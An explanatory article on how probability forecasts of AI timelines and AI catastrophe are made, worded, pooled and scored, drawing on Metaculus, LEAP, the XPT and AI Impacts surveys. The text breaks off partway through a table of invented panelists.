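# How reliable are third-party probability forecasts of AI timelines and AI safety?

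## Who makes probability forecasts about AI, and for whom

A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim about the future, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly concern timing or harm. Timing forecasts, known in the field as "timelines", estimate when AI systems will reach some milestone, such as matching trained professionals at office work. Harm forecasts estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Officials, foundations, companies and journalists all use such numbers, but few produce their own. Most get them from intermediaries, which produce or collect forecasts for others to use but neither build the AI systems nor make the decisions that the forecasts inform.

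### Why people turn to outsiders

The companies that build the most capable AI systems know the most about them, but they also have commercial reasons to slant what they say. Predicting an imminent breakthrough helps a company raise money and recruit, while predicting a distant one helps it argue that regulation can wait. Any particular statement may still be true, but outsiders can't easily tell a sincere forecast from a sales pitch.

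The laboratories' public claims differ considerably from what other informed people expect. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, compared laboratory leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 with the answers of 339 experts. The average expert gave a 23% chance that the panel would, in 2030, judge the world closest to a scenario of "rapid" progress, the one that best fits the leaders' claims. The comparison can't show which group is right.

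Asking one independent expert has the same weakness. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s how often eminent analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war, and wondered what "expert" could then mean. AI experts are no more united. When Murphy and colleagues asked what share of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter of experts said about half or more and the bottom quarter said a tenth or less. Across all the questions that let people give a range, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation, and each expert's stated uncertainty made up the other 49%. So someone who consults a single expert sees only about half of the variation, even if that expert gives a wide range.

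### The kinds of intermediary

Metaculus is the best-known open platform. Anyone can register, give probabilities on questions written by staff and users, and revise them until the question closes. Most forecasters take part out of interest and to earn medals and a public track record. Tournaments also offer small cash prizes. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the human participants in a recent Metaculus Cup, which drew hundreds of entrants, shared $5,000.

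The larger sums come from partners and donors. Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public aims, including wider public access to forecasts. Organisations can also pay Metaculus to host a tournament, set up a private forecasting space or hire "Pro Forecasters". Metaculus normally picks these forecasters from its best-scoring users, and asks for at least 75 resolved questions and a year of experience. *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024), from the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, lists a grant of $2,750,000.

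In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to profit by buying at 30 cents, and onlookers read the price as a probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses mostly play money. Losing traders pay the winners, and the operators of real-money markets make their money largely from fees. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how these markets grew within a year from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry.

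Clients can hire a team to forecast questions they choose. Good Judgment Inc. sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others earned the title on Good Judgment's public website. Samotsvety, a small independent group with strong tournament results, has also taken on commissioned questions and published estimates about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts the price of a hired team at thousands of dollars and the wait at weeks. It adds that looking up a market or Metaculus is cheaper but works only for the few questions of general interest that they carry.

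Research panels recruit people by invitation and pay them to answer the same questions. The largest on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started in June 2025. The panel gets five or six questions about once a month. By the time of the first paper, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year and a superforecaster earns $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the panel.

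The people who answered FRI differed from the group it first set out to reach, which could skew the results. Leading AI laboratories employed 18% of the target group but only 8% of the respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and found that the headline results hardly changed. This suggests that the differences had little effect, but weighting corrects only for measured traits, and the laboratory staff who took part may still think differently from the colleagues who declined. Some respondents also build AI systems, even though FRI does not.

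Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a more intensive exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the probabilities of catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, and tried to change each other's minds. Many of the published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from this tournament.

Surveys of researchers are older and simpler. AI Impacts, a small research organisation, asks people who have published at the main machine-learning conferences when they expect AI to reach various milestones. The respondents know the technology well, but they are not selected for their skill at forecasting. Murphy and colleagues point out that respondents to these surveys were also paid the same amount whether their forecasts were good or bad.

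The newest forecasters are automated. Each is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, inside a "scaffold" that leads it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten tried one from the company FutureSearch on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the program had read 16 websites and started three subsidiary agents, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with reasons. FutureSearch and its competitors Mantic and Preseen sell forecasts, and some of the people behind these companies also bet on Kalshi. Academic users have begun to present automated forecasts alongside human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists answers from all three companies next to Metaculus and expert figures, and warns that the dates differ. Good Judgment's *What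 Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for using superforecasters and AI together, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### How to read a distribution over dates

Someone who is unsure when an event will happen shouldn't name one year. A distributional forecast spreads probability over all the possible answers. Most people find it easiest to read in cumulative form, as the chance that the event has happened by each date. Here is an invented forecast of when robots will first build a house with no human labour on site:

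| By the end of | Chance that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2033 | 25% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2055 | 75% |
| 2080 | 85% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The forecast reaches 50% in 2040, its median date. The quartiles are 2033 and 2055, so half of the probability falls between those years. The last row shows the remaining 10%, for "after 2100 or never".

A median of 2040 does not mean that the forecaster expects the event in 2040. In this table, the most likely single years are 2031 to 2033, at about 5% each, and there is a one-in-four chance that the event happens after 2055 or never. Forecasters report medians partly because they can't calculate an average date when "never" is a possible outcome. On date questions, Metaculus shows the median, both quartiles and the probability beyond the end of the allowed range, which can include both "later" and "never".

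The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI roughly as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' forecasts of the year are conditional on that happening, with a median of 2050 and quartiles at 2039 and 2065.

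To compare them with the invented table one has to multiply. The chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and by 2065 about 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. The unconditional median date lies somewhere between those years, then, and not at 2050. (The sum is rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

### Calibration and two scores

Once the outcomes are known, anyone can compare them with the forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability on each of 20 questions, about 14 of the events happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. For example, someone who knows that a third of all questions end in "yes" can answer 33% every time.

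The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Staff at Metaculus note that a forecaster with no idea can get 0.25 by always saying 50%, so anyone averaging above 0.25 would have done better to do the same.

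The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and a perfect score is zero. With natural logarithms, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses, a 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't.

Brier and log scores rate forecasts similarly for middling probabilities but differ near zero, where most forecasts of catastrophe fall. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster had put at 1% and another at 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, a much larger penalty for the more confident error. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Neither score can be calculated until the outcome is known, which may take decades for a question about 2100.

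### From question to headline

FRI produced the LEAP figure of 2050 in several steps, and most published forecasts of AI timelines are made in a similar way. It first turned the loose idea of AGI into a question with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is settled. These criteria depend on what the panelists themselves will say, so the forecast is partly about future opinion. FRI then collected answers between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and took the median. It paid people for taking part and offers prizes for accuracy, though a prize is probably a weak incentive when a forecast comes due in 2065. Checking the result against events would show whether the method can be trusted, but for this question that may be decades away.

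The heading in FRI's own summary of its AGI forecast gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the text beneath adds that this year holds only if AGI arrives before 2100. A journalist who copies the heading gives readers a single year, without the 26 years between the quartiles or the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree this century that AGI exists.

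## Turning a question about AI into one that can be settled

Nobody can score a forecast of when AI will match humans without resolution criteria, because honest people could disagree about whether it had happened even after the event. Someone has to write those criteria first, as FRI did for LEAP, and each choice in writing them leaves something out.

The question's writer has to decide which people the machine must match, because an average graduate is an easier target than the best tax lawyer. The writer also has to decide what range of work it must do, including whether manual work counts, and how much it can cost, since a system that does an accountant's job for a hundred times her salary won't replace many accountants. Other decisions are whether one system must do everything, whether the date is the day a laboratory builds it, announces it or puts it on sale, and who will rule on disputes.

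This process replaces the vague question people care about with a proxy question they can settle. The parts that get lost are mostly the ones nobody knows how to test, such as whether the system could work on a project unsupervised for six months.

Companies often leave their predictions too vague to settle, so outsiders have to make them more precise. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a more precise version that could be proved true or false, and gave that version about a 6% chance of coming true. The estimate applies only to Redwood's version, and Anthropic could reply that it had meant something weaker.

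The word "timelines" can refer to several events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists what people mean by it, from the first system with some particular ability, to the point where human decisions no longer change the outcome, to everybody's death. Someone could reasonably expect these events to be years apart.

### Metaculus: a list of tests

Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI. The easier one was originally Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and later became Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). So a set of tests that once stood for AGI now stands for something less. A single system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person according to the question:

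- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, at the level that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
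- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs under one name. It should, for instance, be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays a game. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The answer is the date when the system is first publicly described, so a laboratory that kept its system secret for a year would make that date a year later.

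Forecasters who read these rules closely end up forecasting whether their exact terms will be met. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used the Metaculus target, and one trader there spent 500 units of play money on "no", citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" clause. Someone could make that bet while thinking AI is already very capable. Another visitor wanted to bet but refused because the market also required agreement from "industry experts", whom the visitor considered biased.

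The harder Metaculus question concerns the "first general AI system". Its tests need only be ones that at least some humans can pass, according to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its Turing test is adversarial, lasts two hours and lets participants send images and audio as well as text. The system also needs general robotic abilities, which makes this the only major AGI forecast here that depends on robot hardware.

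The XPT, FRI's 2022 tournament, included a similar question about "advanced AI". According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, its criteria cover the two-hour Turing test, competent question answering across diverse fields, interview-level programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but not robotics. Hadshar places this target between the two Metaculus targets in difficulty.

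### LEAP and the XPT: people as the test

No benchmark covers every office job, so for LEAP, FRI defined AGI by comparison with human professionals. To count as AGI, a commercial system must cost no more than five times as much as a human and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the threshold doesn't rise if professionals later get better at their jobs.

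Nobody will check all those occupations one by one, so the Forecasting Research Institute let a majority of the panelists decide the answer. That makes it a meta-question, which asks what other people will say or judge about an event instead of asking about the event itself. The panelists can weigh evidence that no test captures, and their judgement won't become obsolete like an old exam. But the forecaster has to predict the panel's judgement as well as the technology. If the panelists take five years to accept that AGI has arrived, the correct forecast is the date they accept it, five years after AGI arrived.

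A footnote in FRI's write-up defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but the footnote omits the cost limit and the panel, so anyone who quotes it describes a different event from the one in the main text.

The XPT's question about AGI depended on one person's judgment. Forecasters gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so people who answered 75% were presumably forecasting the arrival of AGI and treating him as a stand-in for any sensible judge. FRI probably wanted that, but it means the forecasters didn't take the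 wording literally, and nobody can be sure what question they answered instead.

### The current forecasts, with their events

AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked thousands of researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, paraphrases this as AI doing every task "better or more cheaply" than humans. The 2017 version of the survey, as quoted by Hadshar, says better *and* more cheaply. With "or", a machine that did mediocre work at very low cost would qualify.

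The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Another milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

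In the table, the Metaculus dates come from the platform's list of AGI questions in July 2026.

| Forecast | Event and conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the four easier tests and someone describes it publicly | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the harder tests, including robotics | Median October 2032 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, given that they do so before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 |
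| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same event and condition, also 80% likely | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 (80,000 Hours) | AI can do every task better than humans | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher, given no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
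| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, on the same assumption | 35–65% before 2028 |

A headline could call almost any of these rows "AGI". The dates run from 2027 to 2050.

### How much of the spread comes from different events

Asking the same people about several events shows most clearly how much their forecasts depend on the event chosen. In a case Hadshar reports, the XPT superforecasters gave 2060 as their median date for "advanced AI". FRI later asked the participants in a follow-up survey about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the economy just as profoundly. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance by 2070 to "transformative AI", meaning a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The superforecasters who answered the follow-up had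 also given a median of 2060 in the tournament, so a change in who responded doesn't explain the drop.

LEAP shows a similar gap within one survey. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but put AGI in 2050. People might call both "AI doing professional work", yet the forecasts are 20 years apart. On Metaculus, the forecasts for the easier and harder tests differ by about four years.

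Some of these differences come from inconsistent answers, though, rather than from the events being forecast. The superforecasters in the XPT's follow-up gave a 3% chance that annual growth would exceed 15% at some time before 2100. They had given 3.8% to this happening by 2070, but it can't be less likely by a later date. About 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise by the end of 2072. Participants in the follow-up weren't paid for accuracy, which may have encouraged quick answers.

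The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts contradicted themselves in much the same way. They gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2079. 80,000 Hours points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks. Respondents may have assumed that people would still want humans in some jobs, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought carefully about their answers.

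Definitions can't account for all the disagreement, because groups forecasting the same event also give different answers. On identical criteria, the XPT's experts put "advanced AI" in 2046 and its superforecasters in 2060. The experts gave a 45.5% chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, so the exact figures deserve little weight. LEAP's groups also disagree on the eight-hour software tasks, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

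The 80,000 Hours review labels the forecasts from the XPT, Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety "same definition", but Hadshar's account contradicts this. The XPT's criteria left out robotics, and Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Some of the apparent disagreement between these groups is therefore a difference in what they were forecasting.

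The widest gap in the table is between the AI Futures Project and LEAP, and their different definitions don't explain it. A machine that beats top experts at virtually everything, the AI Futures Project's threshold, would easily meet LEAP's threshold of beating the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks. If anything, then, the AI Futures Project's event should come later. Yet its forecasters give that event a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028, while LEAP's experts give their less demanding one about a 20% chance by 2039, after accounting for the chance that AGI never arrives this century.

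LEAP has its own requirements that the system be on sale at a tolerable price and that the panel agree it exists. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. But a slowdown would need about a 43% chance of happening, and would have to delay such systems until 2040 whenever it happened, to bring even the project's lowest figure of 35% down to LEAP's 20%. I doubt many forecasters believe that, so most of the gap must come from real disagreement or newer information.

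Newer information explains part of the difference. LEAP's survey closed in May 2026, and the AI Futures Project wrote its update in November. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and its report was the biggest influence on the update. Even so, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 in August. People also still disagree about the same evidence. After reading the November update, thezvi put the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

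Nobody can do this kind of sorting for Metaculus and LEAP. LEAP's question covers whole occupations but leaves out robotics, and the harder Metaculus question does the reverse. Neither event implies the other, so the 18-year gap between the medians could come from the definitions, the forecasters or both.

### Easy to settle or worth knowing

80,000 Hours argues that the harder Metaculus question is too strict in one way and too loose in another. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. A system could do most remote jobs and help with scientific research for years before robotics catches up. The question is too loose because it doesn't test for working independently over long periods or having new scientific ideas, so a system could meet every criterion and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

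Together, the two complaints mean that the date could be earlier or later than the one people care about, and a reader can't tell which. One Manifold user tried to measure the problem with a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which resolves according to whether that user feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. It stood at 76% "yes", but with seven traders and play money, this is hardly evidence of anything.

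The AI Futures Project comes close to asking directly about what matters. Its milestone is reached when a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up its AI. That would be an important change whatever the AI scores on tests such as the SAT. But no company is likely to face that exact choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would do, and they could easily disagree about whether the milestone had passed. Precise rules, however, attract people who look for gaps in them. According to Astral Codex Ten, users of prediction markets and Metaculus constantly run into gamed resolution criteria.

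The usual defence of a flawed definition is that its criteria stay fixed, so a change in the forecast is evidence about progress even if the date itself doesn't mean much. 80,000 Hours makes this argument about its graph of Metaculus forecasts, in which the expected wait for AGI fell from 50 years to five within four years. It concedes that the definition has problems but says the graph reflects a broader decline in estimates. Other groups also shortened their forecasts over the same period, which supports the argument.

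Using a fixed target to track AI progress has worked less well recently. When a user opened the Manifold market on weak AGI, the date on the easier Metaculus question was October 2025. The Metaculus median had moved to April 2027 by August 2025 and to August 2028 by July 2026. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's dates mostly moved earlier during 2026. Part of the Metaculus delay is mechanical, because each month without a resolution forces forecasters to move that month's probability to later dates. Part may be due to the question's requirement that the AI play an Atari game. A fixed target is useful for tracking progress only while the obstacles to reaching it are the same ones that hold back AI in general.

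### When the yardstick changes

Question writers control the wording of a question but usually not the tests it refers to. One example is METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

Early in 2026 METR replaced its time horizon measurements with version 1.1, which showed a faster trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to the new version and added newly tested models. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. His median date for an Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off its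 software engineers than stop using AI to write code, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The measurements, the set of tested models and the required horizon all changed in one update, so a reader who sees only the new date can't tell how much each contributed.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction in the other direction, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. LEAP's panelists, forecasting on this same scale, expected the longest 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey began to between 3 and 4 hours at the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

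A bet on whether any model would reach three hours that year would resolve yes based on the first estimate for Mythos, but a later correction of 20% would lower that estimate to about two and a half hours. Unless the rules specify which version of the estimate counts and on what day, the outcome depends on when someone checks it.

The problem gets worse as systems improve. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Settling LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks at 80% success will probably require new, longer tasks, and therefore another version of the measure.

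Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate from that. This measure is closer to the event being forecast, but it depends on good measurements of the speed-up, and the group warns in its November update that companies' self-reports may be too optimistic.

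### A safety question with one man as the answer

Questions about AI safety are even harder to settle, because there is often no benchmark. In 2020 Ought, an organisation working on ways to delegate reasoning, ran a competition on the forum LessWrong about when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. The safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote the criteria for settling the question.

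He imagined talking every year to 2,000 top AI researchers, the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. After talking to each one, he would ask himself whether their work related to AGI, whether they broadly understood the safety community's main concerns, and whether they agreed that at least one unsolved problem should be solved before anyone builds superintelligent AI. The event happens when, for at least half of those doing AGI-related work, the answer to the other two questions is also yes. If that never happens, the forecast resolves as "after 2100".

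This is far more precise than "agree with safety concerns", but small details still made a large difference. One commenter guessed that seven out of nine prominent researchers who met the criteria would agree, and gave a 65% chance of reaching the threshold within a couple of years. The commenter then noticed that they had misread the question and left out researchers who didn't understand the concerns, whom Shah's fraction counts in the denominator. Including them lowered the estimate of current agreement to about a third.

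The standard might also have changed over time. When Shah named the concerns he would look for in 2020, he left out "inner alignment" because safety researchers hadn't yet converged on its importance. Inner alignment is the worry that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. In a later year he might have included it, and a researcher who would have passed under the 2020 list could then have failed.

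Shah did not intend to hold the 2,000 conversations. Ought instead offered $200 for the closest prediction of the distribution Shah would give after reading everyone's arguments, and another $200 for a comment that changed his mind. He had spent about 30 minutes on his first distribution and planned to spend two to five hours on the second. Ought hoped that, if outsiders could predict his updated distribution, Shah could adopt their prediction nine times out of ten and do the full work only the tenth time.

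Shah told participants who found the question unclear to assume whatever they thought he would assume. This is a sensible way to save an expert's time, but it rewards knowledge of the expert. One participant put a 75% probability on Shah taking a broad view of "AGI-related" work. Shah's final distribution put 3% on a majority already agreeing, up from 0.1%, and 40% on "after 2100 or never", up from 35%.

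Ethan Perez won the prize for accuracy. He started from Shah's first distribution, assumed that Shah wouldn't change it much, and adjusted the probability for each period according to how many comments argued for a change and how many votes those comments had. He multiplied the probability for 2020 to 2022 by four and changed the rest by 10 to 20%. To do this, he had to predict how Shah would react to the comments, but he hardly needed a view of what AI researchers would come to believe.

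## Collecting and pooling distributions

Hardly anyone can draw a full probability distribution over future dates from scratch, so intermediaries ask each forecaster for a few points on it, usually three, and combine everyone's answers into one forecast. Some fit a full curve to each forecaster's points before combining them. The published date depends on these methods as well as on what the forecasters believe.

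### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

AI Impacts has run its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. Each respondent gave three points on a probability distribution per milestone. AI Impacts randomly split the respondents into two groups, asking one how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

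Someone with a settled opinion would describe the same curve either way, but the researchers did not. These are the median raw answers for "high-level machine intelligence", as tabulated by Adamczewski (2024) in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*:

| What AI Impacts asked for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
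| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents asked to name a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities gave 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues got a 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the difference must come from the wording. The published median of 2047 combines both groups. It would have been about 2040 if AI Impacts had asked everyone for years, and about 2057 if it had asked everyone for probabilities.

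The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, in the same direction, and it also affects forecasts about single jobs. Researchers asked for the probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% said 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues count these effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own results. They also cite a more extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers first showed them the odds of some other rare events.

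Comparisons over time are less affected, because AI Impacts combines the two versions of the question in the same way each time. In the 2022 survey, the combined answers put a 50% chance 37 years away. In 2023, even the version that produces later dates put it 34 years away, so the researchers really had shifted toward earlier dates.

### Tasks or occupations

Changing one noun in the question makes a bigger difference. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every *task* "better and more cheaply than human workers", which is its definition of high-level machine intelligence. (The "or" in the 80,000 Hours paraphrase is therefore a mistake.) It asks others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls "full automation of labor". In 2023 the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts ran its next survey in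 December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that survey's dates as 2042 and 2098, which are both earlier but still 56 years apart.

Such a gap is odd if occupations are just bundles of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, offers one explanation, which is that full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability. But in both versions, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Some respondents may have ignored these instructions.

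The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. They were probably still thinking of the hardest cases when they answered. The people who got the question about tasks were not asked these earlier questions, and AI Impacts told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

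Adamczewski regards the two questions as different wordings of the same one, and pools the answers. With some other changes to the method, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He pools them so that writers who cite the survey can't pick the date they prefer. Of the seven papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks.

It also means that 2073 isn't anybody's answer to a question AI Impacts asked. Adamczewski replies that the published dates already merge two wordings, since AI Impacts combines the people who named years with the people who named probabilities. That is a fair point about consistency, but the 69-year gap between the dates from two similar questions is important information about the respondents, and a single date in between hides it.

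### Fitting a curve to three points

Each respondent gives only three points, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to their answers to fill in the years between. Gamma distributions are smooth, lopsided curves that start at zero and have two adjustable parameters. Two parameters are enough to match two points exactly, but usually not three. Respondents never see the curve fitted to their answers.

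When a curve can't match all three points, AI Impacts chooses the one that minimises

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability the person gave and qᵢ is the probability on the curve. By this measure, turning somebody's 90% into almost 100% is no worse than turning their 50% into 60%. Adamczewski shows what this can do. One respondent thought there was a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The respondent had left a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait, and the curve reduced it to one in 5,000.

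He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He would rather minimise the log loss,

−Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)],

which penalises a curve heavily for near-certainty that the respondent didn't express. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Adamczewski developed these himself and the software for them is a paid product, so he had a commercial reason to find that they mattered. He reports that neither change makes much difference to the pooled forecast. The bad fits distort what particular people think about unlikely outcomes, but most fits are acceptable and the group's dates hardly move.

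### Dates that hold only if the event happens

The AGI dates that the Forecasting Research Institute published for LEAP's experts hold only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Treating the median answers as one person's, and multiplying by the 80% chance of that condition, gives the overall chances:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
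| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If we draw a straight line between the rows for 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This unconditional median is seven years later than the date in FRI's heading. The gap between the conditional and unconditional medians grows quickly as the event becomes less likely. For someone who gives AGI a 55% chance this century, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the conditional chance reaches 91%. Someone who gives it 45% has no unconditional median before 2100, but could still report a conditional median of 2050.

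Medians that come from different people can throw this sum off, as three invented panelists show:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
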